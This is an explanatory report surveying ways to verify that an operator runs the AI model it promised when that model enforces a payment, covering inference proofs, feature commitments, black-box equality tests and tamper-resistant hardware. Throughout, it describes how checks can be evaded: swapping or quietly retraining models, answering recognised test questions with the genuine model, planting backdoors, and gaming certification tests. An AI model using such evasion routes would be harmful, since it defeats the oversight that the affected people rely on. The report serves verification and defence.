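A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron's value is

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij · a_i)

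where the a_i are the values of the neurons that feed into it, the w_ij are the weights on those connections, and φ is a fixed function. The operator records all the values, builds a Merkle tree over the record, and sends the root along with its answer. The verifier picks an output neuron at random. The operator reveals the weights and values that feed into it, and the verifier checks the equation. The verifier then picks one of the neurons that fed into the first and repeats the check, until the path reaches the input, which the operator cannot change. Checking isolated neurons would have been simpler, but in the experiments different models diverged mainly in the later layers, and a check in an early layer would usually have passed.

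The guarantee, called *other-model soundness*, covers an operator that runs a different model and submits that model's genuine record, provided the two models give substantially different answers. It requires that models that answer differently leave clearly different records, and that the path check detect the difference. If these conditions fail with probabilities of at most ε₁ and ε₂, a substitution goes undetected with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂. In experiments with image classifiers and Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), the check detected every model that behaved very differently from the declared one.

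The guarantee does not cover an operator that makes up an answer and fabricates a record to match. Anchuri and colleagues tried several kinds of forgery, and none escaped detection on any of millions of paths. But they have no general proof for language models and call this an open problem. They also show that checking a single path has at most a 1/N chance of detecting tampering that changes as little as possible, where N is the number of neurons in the widest layer. If N is 10,000, the residents would need to check at least 46,000 paths for a 99% chance of detection.

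Anchuri and colleagues recommend the method for operators that answer many questions and face penalties if caught cheating, because even a small chance of detection on each answer adds up. The dividend involves only one question a year, and cheating on it could gain $1 billion. Producing a proof in milliseconds therefore has no benefit here, and the method's weaker guarantee is a serious drawback. Their result for models that can only answer yes or no may still be useful. The guarantee for these models covers every kind of cheating, because the only possible false answer is the opposite one. The operator could ask such a model whether each item in the accounts counts as profit, then use a simple program to do the addition. Nobody has tested the method on such a task.

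### Committing to internal traces before the question

In some checks, the verifier asks about a model's internal state only after the model has answered, so an operator can pass by routing the verifier's questions to the declared model. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) prevents this by requiring the operator to commit to a trace of the model's internal features before the verifier asks about them.

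The scheme uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that translates a model's internal state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each token, the operator records the 32 most active features. It builds a Merkle tree over the records and publishes the root with its answer. The verifier chooses which tokens to inspect only after the root is published. It compares the revealed features with reference values for the declared model and rejects the answer if the average distance, measured in units of normal rounding noise, exceeds a fixed threshold.

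Liu tried 17 forms of substitution, some using models trained to imitate the declared one. The scheme rejected all 17 on models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. It also accepted all 112 honest runs on the smallest model. The extra work was at most 2.1% when the server handled 32 requests together and 18.5% when it handled one.

The commitment does not prove that the recorded features belong to the answer the operator gave. An operator can run both models, commit to the features of the declared one and deliver the answer of the other. Liu measured the cost of doing so at 97% of the cost of honest service. That leaves almost no incentive for a company that wants to save on computing by substituting a cheap model, which is the kind of cheating Liu set out to deter. But the operator in the example wants to save $1 billion on the dividend, and the cost of running a second model is tiny by comparison.

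### Proving a sample of the work

Song, an independent researcher, combines commitments, sampling and zero-knowledge proof in FlashProve-Next. The design keeps the weights, architecture and any hidden instructions secret, and lets the servers run in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The operator first publishes a commitment to the model and its settings. The server records intermediate values as it answers. Afterwards, a second program commits to this record, and a random draw selects some blocks of calculation and some tokens. The program then proves that each selected item follows from its recorded inputs, within a strict limit on rounding error.

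An accepted proof supports the claim that the operator holds a record of a computation that fits the committed weights, formats, hidden instructions and rule for picking tokens, and that this computation generated this answer to this request. It also supports the claim that the share of the calculation that is faulty and the share of tokens picked wrongly are both below public thresholds.

Both thresholds are 50% by default, so an operator could skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and the proof would still pass. Song chose these values with commercial shortcuts in mind, since a company that serves a cheaper model usually changes nearly everything. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. Even then, an operator could alter 100 tokens in an order of 1,000,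 and changing $10 billion to $9 billion may take only one or two. Song says the system does not protect against small changes made to the output after the full computation. For the dividend, someone would have to check every step and every token, which amounts to a full proof.

The claim is also, in Song's words, about "possession of a compliant trace, not about which GPU executed what". An operator could compute the trace later, on any machine. Song considers this harmless because it takes at least as much computing as honest work, which again assumes that the operator's motive is to save on computing. An operator could still produce a valid proof of an answer that nobody uses.

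Proving an answer still takes much longer than generating it. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model, an answer that took 5.5 seconds to generate took about 570 seconds to prove and 11 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Song has also produced proofs for a 4-billion-parameter model, but with only six samples. To keep costs down on a commercial service, Song suggests proving about 1% of answers.

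### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What it establishes | Who must cooperate | Cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TOPLOC* | The published model processed this text, allowing for rounding | Operator (weights, text, fingerprints) and an auditor with GPUs | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus one pass over the text | 32 billion parameters, in *INTELLECT-2* |
| zkLLM | The committed private weights gave this answer | Operator | 803 seconds a proof | 13 billion |
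| FlashProve | The committed private weights gave this answer | Operator | 71–93 times the time to read the text | 400.7 billion |
| *Sable* | The committed public weights gave exactly this answer | Operator, or anyone else with the weights and the input | For models that use only some of their weights per token, 6–11 times FlashProve's per weight used | About 30 billion |
| Anchuri and colleagues | One random path fits the committed weights | Operator, which reveals some weights | Milliseconds | 7 billion |
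| Liu | The committed features resemble those of the declared model | Operator | 2.1% extra in batches of 32, 18.5% singly | 9 billion |
| Song | The operator holds a record that is faulty only below public thresholds | Operator | About 100 times the time to write the answer | 0.6 billion in full, 4 billion with few samples |

Nearly every method in the table requires the operator's cooperation. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of AI services and found no cryptographic or hardware protection against the provider that customers could adopt by themselves. Outsiders can run statistical tests without the operator's help. The promise has to include everything in the table from the beginning, while the operator still has a reason to agree.

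### When a certified model fails on new cases

A proof of inference shows that a committed model produced an order, but residents who can't see the weights also want to know whether that model judges accounts fairly. The operator could offer what researchers call cryptographic certification, such as a zero-knowledge proof that the model got 99% of a set of test accounts right.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, show that such a certificate may say little about how a model performs on new cases. A provider that knew the test data in advance obtained a valid certificate of more than 99% accuracy for a model that got less than 30% right on new cases of the same kind. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and test data did not reveal the problem. Of nine published certification schemes, six were at least partly vulnerable.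 In each case the cryptography worked as designed and the proofs were true, but the schemes relied on the assumption that a good test result would carry over to other cases.

The remedy is to test the model on data that is independent of it and its training data. The provider must commit to the model before seeing the test, and the auditors need new data each time, because a provider that has learned much of a test can prepare for it. Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes under these rules also has the certified property in the wider population of cases, within a small margin of error.

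The residents' auditors could write several thousand sets of accounts, keep them secret until the operator has committed to the enforcing model, and write new ones for every later version. They should score the answers by dollars as well as by items, because a model that classifies 99% of items correctly may still misjudge the one item that contains a tenth of the profit. The guarantee covers only the population from which the auditors drew their tests. If the operator earns most of its money in ten years from a business that no test account included, the certificate would not cover that income.

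### One valuable ruling a year

Even a full proof would be affordable for the dividend, where $1 billion is in dispute. Suppose the enforcing model needs ten minutes on eight GPUs to read the accounts and write its order. At FlashProve's ratio, a full proof would take 12 to 16 hours on the same GPUs and cost at most about $1,240, at $10 per GPU-hour. With an overhead of 1,000 times, it would take a week and cost about $13,000.

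The payment does not have to wait for the proof either. In an arrangement that South and colleagues call "predict, then prove", the model's answer is available immediately and the proof follows. The bank could pay the residents the amount in the order in January and hold a further sum from the operator in reserve until a valid proof arrived. If none came by the end of February, the residents would receive the reserve. Without such a rule, an operator that cheated one year could withhold that year's proof.

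The length of the accounts is a harder problem than the price. Song's most thorough test covered 152 tokens, while the books of a company with $50 billion in profit could run to many millions. The operator could divide them into sections and prove a ruling on each, with a final proof for the total. South and colleagues note that once a model has produced its answers, many computers can work on the proofs in parallel. But a model that reads one section at a time may miss a transfer that makes sense only alongside an entry in another section, and the operator could separate such entries because it decides how to arrange its books.

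An operator willing to publish the weights can avoid most of this. The parties would agree on a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and the residents, a university and a rival state could each run it on the full accounts and compare the results exactly. A proof would then be a convenience for people without GPUs. The case for zero-knowledge proofs, which are slow and expensive, is strongest when the operator has a good reason to keep the enforcing model private. An operator whose model only calculates a dividend would have to explain why it should be private.

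## The case for testing the system from outside

None of the checks described so far will work if an operator regrets its promise and stops producing attestations, fingerprints or proofs. Researchers who audit commercial AI services have developed tests that need only answers from the provider. A citizen asks the service and a trusted reference copy of the model the same questions, then compares their answers.

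Without such tests, users can miss even large changes. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that faults in Anthropic's servers in 2025 degraded the answers to as many as 16% of requests to one of its models and went undetected for weeks. Yet of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, only model equality testing, which dates from 2024, lets customers check for themselves that they are getting the model they paid for. Several other methods appeared in 2026.

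### Comparing two sets of answers

Because a language model picks its tokens partly at random, even an unmodified one can give different answers to the same question. The auditor therefore has to determine whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain, using what statisticians call a two-sample test.

In a hypothetical test, the residents' auditors describe a payment the operator received from an affiliate and ask whether it counts as profit. They ask the reference copy and the operator's system 100 times each.

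| Invented example | "Counts as profit" | "Does not count" |
|---|---|---|
| Reference copy | 80 | 20 |
| Operator's system | 60 | 40 |

To find out how often chance would produce a gap this large, the auditors can write the 200 answers on cards, shuffle them and deal them into two piles of 100. If they do this 1,000 times, only about three deals will produce a gap of 20 or more. The two systems are therefore very unlikely to be the same.

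Auditors usually decide in advance to raise an alarm only if chance would produce such a gap less than 5% of the time. That 5% is the *false-alarm rate*, the share of unmodified systems that the test flags. The test's *power* is the share of modified systems it flags. If the operator's system returns "counts as profit" 60% of the time in the long run and the reference copy 80%, a test that puts 100 questions to each has a power of roughly 85%.

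Smaller changes require many more questions. If *p* and *q* are the two systems' shares of "counts as profit" answers, a test with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80% needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

questions to each system. With the reference copy at 80%, this gives:

| Operator's system says "counts as profit" | Questions to each system |
|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 80 |
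| 70% | 290 |
| 75% | 1,100 |
| 79% | 25,600 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. Chauvin and colleagues show that the same rule holds for small changes to a model's weights, even with the best possible test on a given question.

### Model equality testing

Most answers are longer than yes or no, and two honest answers to the same question are rarely identical. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare answers token by token. They calculate

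D = s(R, R) + s(T, T) − 2 × s(R, T)

where s(R, R) is the average number of positions at which two answers from the reference copy have the same token, s(T, T) is the same average for the tested system, and s(R, T) is the average for one answer from each. If both systems run the same model, the three averages are equal apart from chance, and D is close to zero. Suppose that two reference answers match in 20 places on average, two answers from the tested system also match in 20, and mixed pairs match in only 15. D is then 20 + 20 − 30 = 10. This is a version of a measure called *maximum mean discrepancy*. To learn how large D can become by chance, the auditors calculate it many times for pairs of samples that both come from the reference copy.

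In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia paragraph, with an average of ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%. They tested four distortions on five models. Three were ways of storing the weights with fewer digits, which makes a model cheaper to run. The fourth was a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. In the median case, the test detected the distorted model 77.4% of the time, but it did so much less often when the loss of digits was mildest.

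Retraining, which they tested separately, matters more for the dividend. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples. After one pass through the examples, the test caught the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test questions came from Wikipedia. Retraining the enforcing model to be lenient about licence fees might therefore also change its answers to unrelated questions. Swapping in a different model was easier to detect. The test caught every swap except some between closely related models, where its power was about 75%.

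Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that did not match those from Meta's published weights, and some of the eleven differed more than a different company's model would have.

Critics have found the method less reliable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that for smaller models stored with fewer digits, its chance of detecting a change stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is no better than flagging systems at random with a 5% false-alarm rate. The paper also reports large differences between unmodified copies of one model running on different software. The residents' auditors should therefore run their reference copy on the software the operator says it uses, and treat an alarm as a reason to investigate.

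### Tests that need one word per answer

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, identifies models from their answers to requests such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own bias. Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner put ten such tasks in four languages to 165 models, which cost $34.44 in total.

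An auditor checks a service by measuring the distance between its distribution of answers and the reference distribution, and rejects the service if the distance exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more impostors but also rejects more honest services. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where the auditor is as likely to reject an honest service as to accept an impostor.

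| Kinds of question | Approximate number of one-word answers | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

An error rate of 7% is too high for taking an operator to court over $1 billion, though it is good enough for choosing between chatbots. The dividend is also a harder case than these figures suggest, because Bruckner's impostors were other models, while a lenient version of the enforcing model would closely resemble the original. The method also excludes models that always reason before they answer, as an enforcing model probably would.

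Chauvin and colleagues compare a service with its own earlier answers, so they need no outside reference copy. At the lowest randomness setting, a model nearly always begins its answer to a given question with the same token. The exceptions are questions for which two tokens are almost tied for first place, where even a tiny change in the weights can change which token ranks first. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the randomness approaches zero, small changes become impossible to detect with ordinary questions and ever easier to detect with tied ones. On most commercial services, they needed fewer than 1,500 requests to find such questions. Their test costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that uses only a service's answers.

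Residents could collect tied questions on the day of the promise and repeat them every month. If the operator also had to reveal the probability of each token, residents could detect much smaller changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that, with these probabilities, a one-token question is enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning. But such a sensitive test would also detect changes that don't affect the dividend.

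### False accusations after authorised changes

Operators have legitimate reasons to change how they run a model. They may switch its reasoning mode, add instructions or adjust its randomness, and the promise may allow all of this. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to honest operators that make such changes. The study used coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software.

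When Lu and colleagues compared one model with a single reference configuration, their own tests wrongly rejected the service in 68.6% of audits of honest services. Model equality testing rejected every honest service that had switched reasoning off. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model from its answers at the limits of its knowledge. In its original evaluation, it detected all 155 substitutions and rejected none of the 16 unchanged services, but Lu and colleagues found that it rejected an honest service in an authorised reasoning mode in 67.5% of audits.

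When Lu and colleagues made their audits four times as long, the average rate of false accusations across six sets of tests rose from 23.7% to 37.0%. An authorised change alters the system's answers, and a larger sample makes any real difference easier to detect.

CertClaim controls the rate in four steps.

1. The parties list every configuration the operator may use.
2. The auditors run the genuine model in each configuration and record how it behaves.
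3. They compare the operator's system with each configuration, using shuffling tests like the one with the cards on several kinds of evidence.
4. They reject the operator's claim only if the evidence rules out every configuration on the list.

An honest operator uses one of the listed configurations, and the test wrongly rules out that configuration at most 5% of the time. The auditors therefore accuse at most 5% of honest operators, however long the list and however many questions they ask. In the experiment with 68.6% false accusations, using the full list reduced the rate to 1.4%. CertClaim could still detect 97% of substitutes on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its main failures were blends of the genuine model with a small share of a related one. Some of these blends changed the system's behaviour less than an authorised change did.

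The transparency log could hold the list of configurations for the dividend. The residents would want a short list, because the operator can choose whichever entry produces the lowest payment.

### Changes that affect few answers

The figures so far mostly describe systems in which every answer comes from the modified model. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks at services that use a cheaper model for only some requests. The auditor needs the declared model's published weights to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. After adjusting for the service's randomness setting, the auditor counts the answers that are still too surprising.

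On 26 honest services, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When an older version of the model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected the substitution 33% of the time with 200 requests and 62% with 400, in the hardest of the four main settings. When the older version wrote a twentieth, the detection rate with 200 requests fell to 9%. Model equality testing, once adjusted to tolerate the same honest variations, detected none of the one-in-ten substitutions in the settings where the researchers compared the two tests.

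A lenient enforcing model might give different answers to far fewer questions than that. Suppose the change affects one question in 10,000. If the auditors choose 200 questions at random, they have a 2% chance of including an affected one. They would need about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance.

The residents know where the operator would benefit from cheating, so targeted questions are better than random ones. Gao and colleagues designed their test so that people could use it on their own tasks. The auditors could write questions about affiliates, licence fees and deferred income. Even if they missed the exact topic, the side effects of retraining might reveal a change. But an operator that fears discovery will try to limit those side effects, and a change that concerns a single affiliate may never appear unless someone asks about that affiliate. An inspector with access to the weights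 could look for it by other means.

### Questions that the operator recognises

An operator that recognises a test can behave well during it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Bruckner replies that auditors can reword and translate everyday questions without limit and mix them with ordinary requests. Imitating the original model on all of these questions would take nearly as much work as running it, so cheating would save little. Bruckner has not yet tested the effect of rewording and does not claim a cryptographic guarantee. As with Liu's scheme, the argument about savings applies to companies that want to spend less on computing, not to an operator with $1 billion at stake.

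Lu and colleagues tested CertClaim against an operator that recognised half of one kind of test question and answered those with the genuine model. The detection rate for the two closest imitations fell to 15% and 10%, but CertClaim still detected the substitutes whose ordinary work differed clearly from the genuine model's in every audit. Lu and colleagues also found that test tasks were very hard to tell apart from real requests when both came from the same projects. Auditors of the dividend can only partly copy this method. They can invent realistic accounts, but the operator wrote the real ones and will always recognise them.

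### Reasoning summaries and a secret key

An auditor can make a test harder to fool if the operator cooperates once, at the beginning. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe such a test in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, using the short reasoning summaries that many AI services display with an answer. The auditor uses a secret key to choose a set of words for each model and trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries use those words slightly more often. Later, the auditor needs only a summary and the key to check whether the words appear as often as they should.

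At a 1% false-alarm rate, the test detected 97.5% to 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the subject, and 87.4% in the worst case. The models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Heavy rewriting of the summaries reduced average detection to 79%, and in the worst case 63% of forged summaries passed.

Three features limit its use for the dividend. Residents would have to trust whoever holds the key. Zhang and colleagues define a model's identity by its family and size, so a lenient version of the enforcing model would count as the same model. The test also covers only the summary, and a payment order produced separately could come from another model.

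### Access to the enforcing model

The companies in these studies sell answers to the public, so anyone can test their models for a few dollars. An enforcing model that reads one set of accounts each January has no customers, and the operator could keep everyone else from using it. Outside testing is therefore possible only if the promise gives residents the right to question the model throughout the year.

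The residents also need something to compare the system with. If the operator has published the weights, they can run their own reference copy. Zhou and colleagues note that outsiders can compare a closed model only with its own past answers, so without published weights the residents would have to collect a large set of answers on the day of the promise and a new set after every authorised update.

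Auditors with both the weights and the accounts can rerun the ruling, which gives stronger evidence than any sample of questions. Outside tests are most useful to residents who are not allowed to see the accounts. If those residents have public access and a good reference, the results above suggest they would fare as follows.

| What the operator does | Would outside tests catch it? |
|---|---|
| Replaces the enforcing model with a different one for all requests | Very probably, with a few hundred questions |
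| Retrains it to be more lenient in general | Probably, with hundreds or thousands of questions |
| Adds an instruction to exclude doubtful income | Probably, if the auditors ask about doubtful income |
| Retrains it to overlook one affiliate | Only if someone asks about that affiliate or the retraining has side effects |
| Sends only the real accounts to a lenient model | No |
| Falsifies the accounts or alters the payment order | No |
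| Placed a backdoor in the model before the promise | No, because the reference copy has the same backdoor |

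## The case for purpose-built hardware that all parties can inspect

An operator can pass every outside test and still send the real accounts to a lenient model. Attestation can expose that, but manufacturers designed today's attesting chips mainly to protect cloud customers from software attacks. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out that Nvidia did not claim its confidential mode could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. They propose building new hardware on the assumption that its owner may attack it, and publishing the design so that every party to a promise can examine it.

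*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes purpose-built hardware called a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, commissioned three reports on flexHEG, and this one is the overview. It was written with rival states in mind, since they might want to prove to each other how they train and use AI without revealing secrets. The same hardware could guard a model that enforces public obligations.

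### A second processor in a sealed box

A flexHEG device is a sealed box that contains an *accelerator* (a GPU or another chip built for AI), its memory, and a much simpler chip called the *guarantee processor*. In the most secure version, all data and instructions must pass through the guarantee processor to reach the accelerator, so it can read, encrypt or block them. It also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign statements about the accelerator's work.

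The accelerator can remain an ordinary commercial product whose inner workings only the manufacturer knows. Only the guarantee processor has to be open to inspection, and its designers can publish everything about it because it is small and does not compete on speed. It still needs some computing power, since one way to check the accelerator is to repeat a random part of its calculations. Petrie and Aarne suggest about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

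The box itself, the *secure enclosure*, can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector see afterwards that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one reacts immediately. In one tamper-responsive design, sensors detect any break in a mesh of fine wires running through the walls. The device then erases its secret key, so that it can no longer sign anything, and can also destroy the accelerator by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. The tamper circuits are separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set them off remotely.

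Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough to verify what a chip has done. A guarantee about what it will do requires a tamper response, because otherwise the owner could cut out the guarantee processor and carry on.

### How the device would refuse a different model

Petrie and colleagues describe a use called *controlled deployment*, in which a developer encrypts a model so that only approved flexHEG devices can run it. For the dividend, the parties would reverse the restriction so that the device accepts only one approved model.

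1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores the public keys of everyone who may approve a change of rules.
2. Those parties sign a rule that contains the root digest of the enforcing model's weights and the digests of its software and standing instructions.
3. In January the operator loads the model, and the guarantee processor hashes the files on their way to the accelerator.
4. If every digest matches, the guarantee processor lets the accelerator start. If one differs, it discards the files and blocks the accelerator.
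5. During the ruling, it rereads parts of the accelerator's memory and repeats random calculations, to confirm that the approved weights are still in use.
6. It signs the payment order together with the digests of the accounts and the model.

Loading a model need not take long. Petrie and Aarne would most like to put the guarantee processor in the network controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the data centre. Current controllers handle up to 100 gigabytes a second, so a 554-gigabyte model could pass through in under six seconds if the hashing circuit kept up.

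A trusted execution environment reports what a machine has loaded but lets the owner load something else. A flexHEG device would block the change. That block gives residents little protection by itself, because an operator with a lenient model can run it on another machine. They benefit more from the operator's inability to change the rule unilaterally. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, count this among the main attractions for states, since no member of an agreement could abandon it overnight by rewriting the rules. Likewise, an operator that wanted to back out of its promise would need the other signers' consent before the device accepted a different model.

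### From a software update to a new chip

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to introduce such guarantees.

| Option | Time to deploy | Resistance to a determined owner |
|---|---|---|
| Software in existing trusted execution environments | Shortest | Probably insecure against a sophisticated owner with free physical access; cannot block other software |
| New firmware (the built-in code that runs a chip) | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Harder to replace than software, but open to some physical attacks |
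| Parts added to existing accelerators | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Better with a good enclosure, but easier to detach than a built-in part |
| A guarantee processor built into new accelerators | 3.7–7.9 years until such chips displace older ones in frontier development | Best of the four |

The last estimate combines 1–4 years to change the leading chip designs with 2.7–3.9 years for the previous generation to become obsolete. The residents could ignore the wait for obsolescence, because one suitable machine is enough for one ruling a year.

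Petrie and Aarne put the price of a serious outside research programme at $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its separate projects total roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the results. About 24 of those person-years would go into developing a way to record and check any calculation an accelerator might perform. A device that only compares digests could do without much of this work. They guess that data centres would tolerate an extra cost for the finished hardware of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulators required it, and 20% with strong political support.

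Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, but they could not estimate what doing so would cost per device. When they wrote, four products with the highest American security rating for such enclosures were on sale. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model.

They answer that the hardware only has to make cheating cost more than it gains. That works well for a treaty on AI training, where a cheat might have to open thousands of enclosures without anyone noticing. The operator in the example has to open only one, and gains $1 billion for each year the tampering goes unnoticed. Hardware good enough for the treaty could therefore be too weak to protect the dividend.

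Repairs should be less of a problem for a system that enforces the dividend. AI hardware breaks down often, and every repair is an occasion to open the machine. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 GPUs that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about once every 1,850 GPU-days. At that rate, a sealed machine with eight GPUs would run for more than 200 days between interruptions on average, far longer than the minutes a ruling takes.

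### A retrofit without a chip that both sides trust

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) rejects the idea of a single trusted chip, arguing that rival states cannot realistically agree on one. The working paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip without adding components or altering its layout, and the change was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

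Cankaya would instead leave the operator's machines as they are and watch the cables that connect them to the outside. Each party brings computers that only it trusts, and the parties check each other's output.

| Part | Who supplies it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and stored data | Operator | Verifier, by asking for samples |
| Network taps, which hash all traffic | Verifier | Operator, by recomputing the hashes |
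| Equipment that forwards the hashes and removes hidden signals | Operator | Verifier, by comparing what went in with what came out |
| Optical splitters and one-way links | Commercial suppliers | Both, in a laboratory if necessary |
| Auditing computers | Operator, verifier and a third party, one set each | One another |

Both sides need to trust only the splitters and other parts without digital logic. The simplest splitter is made of fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. It copies a light signal, so the operator sees exactly what the verifier's tap sends out and can confirm that it contains only hashes.

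In January the operator's machines would receive the accounts and send back a payment order, and the taps would hash both. The residents' auditors would then ask to see the traffic from that hour. The operator would have to bring the original data into a sealed room in its own data centre, so the accounts would never leave the building. In that room, the three sets of auditing computers would check the data against the hashes and rerun the ruling. If all three agreed, the room would release a short verdict. Missing or mismatched data would count as a failed audit.

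Small, secure computers are too slow to rerun a large model, so Cankaya pairs one with a fast accelerator, even though such accelerators are too complicated to trust. The small computer gives the accelerator the inputs but withholds the answer the operator claims to have obtained, so a corrupted accelerator can't fake a match.

Auditors would check random samples from a busy data centre, but they don't need to sample for the dividend, because they know which task matters and can ask for it every time.

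Cankaya wants a system that takes weeks or months to install and costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. In exchange, the parties must secure the building. Cankaya assumes that cameras, sensors or guards record who enters and which devices they touch, because a cable that bypassed the taps would defeat the system. FlexHEG's designers hope that a good enclosure will make most of this surveillance unnecessary.

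### Who makes the chips

An operator that owes $10 billion may own a chip company, or be a government that can put pressure on one. Aarne and Petrie consider three ways to obtain a guarantee processor that such an operator has not corrupted. The parties could adopt an existing open design after a detailed review. They could design a new one together and justify each choice, which would make it harder to insert a deliberate weakness. Or each side could supply its own processor, both housed in the same box, and the device would lock unless the two gave identical outputs.

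Two processors might raise the cost of the security parts from 5% to 10% of the system's price. They would also bring flexHEG close to Cankaya's approach, since neither side would have to trust the other's chip. But something inside the enclosure still has to compare the outputs, and both sides have to trust that enclosure. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different party. Cankaya avoids the problem by having each side watch the other's output through glass splitters, which works only in a guarded building.

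### Checking a sample against the design

An honest design is no help if the factory produces something else. Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors take about one finished device in 1,000, test its behaviour, confirm that it disables itself when someone tampers with it, and compare detailed images of at least some of the chips with the published design. If a factory had slipped *n* bad devices into its output, the chance of selecting at least one would be

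1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

For 1,000 bad devices, that is 63%. For the single bad device that a dishonest operator needs, it is 0.1%.

Aarne and Petrie also propose assigning devices to customers at random, which matters more for the dividend than inspecting a sample does. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 devices, inspectors examine ten, and a public lottery decides which of the others the operator receives. The operator would have to corrupt half of the devices to have an even chance of receiving a corrupted one, and the chance that all ten inspected devices were sound would then be about 1 in 1,000. If it corrupted only a tenth, it would escape detection by the inspectors about 35% of the time, but would then have only a 10% chance of receiving a corrupted device.

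These figures hold only if inspectors can recognise a bad chip when they examine one, which Cankaya doubts. They also cover only the chips' transit from the factory to the operator, after which the residents depend on the enclosure.

### Who may change the rules

A flexHEG device accepts a new rule only if enough of the agreed parties have signed it. For the dividend, there might be five signers: the operator, the residents' auditors, a court, a university and a foreign government. If the device required four signatures, the operator would have to persuade three other signers before it could install a lenient model. The operator also could not block a security repair on its own, which it could do if the device required all five signatures.

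Aarne and Petrie would also have each version of the rules expire after a set period, such as three months, so that nobody could keep using an old version with a known flaw. A device without a current version would lock. Any required signer could therefore shut devices down by refusing to sign a new version, so Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller number of signers extend the existing version while talks continue.

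Enough signers might also secretly approve a second rule that admits a lenient model. Petrie and Aarne note that it is easy to prove that someone signed a rule but very hard to prove that they did not. They suggest keeping each signer's key in a device that numbers its signatures, so that a missing number would reveal a secret signature. The residents could also insist on a guarantee processor that ignores any rule not yet in the transparency log.

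### When an enclosure reports tampering

FlexHEG is meant above all to prevent forbidden uses of AI, so a disabled chip is a safe outcome. But when the chip enforces payment of the dividend, a disabled chip is the outcome a dishonest operator would most want. The operator could damage its own device on December 31, report an accident, and face no valid payment order in January. Letting the rules expire would have the same effect.

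As with a missing proof, the bank could make a default payment from a reserve until a second device, held by the court, has made the ruling. The payment would equal last year's amount plus a surcharge.

Such a default would also ease what Cankaya calls the attribution problem, which is that a failed check looks the same whether it was caused by fraud, a software fault or a stray cosmic ray. The arrangement will soon collapse if the residents treat every fault as fraud, but accepting every excuse would let the operator explain away any failed check. Cankaya recommends long testing beforehand to learn which false alarms are common, and an agreed series of steps in which the operator discloses progressively more until the cause is clear. With a default payment, the residents would not have to wait for their money while experts worked out the cause.

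### Chips outside the scheme

Millions of accelerators without guarantee processors already exist. Aarne and Petrie would register the ones in data centres, inspect a random selection, and rely on intelligence agencies to look for hidden facilities. They concede that a perfect count would be very difficult but argue that it is unnecessary because only large clusters can train the most powerful models.

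A lenient model for the dividend, though, could run on one unregistered server. The residents would again have to rely on the bank to reject any payment order that lacked a guarantee processor's signature.

### What engineers have built so far

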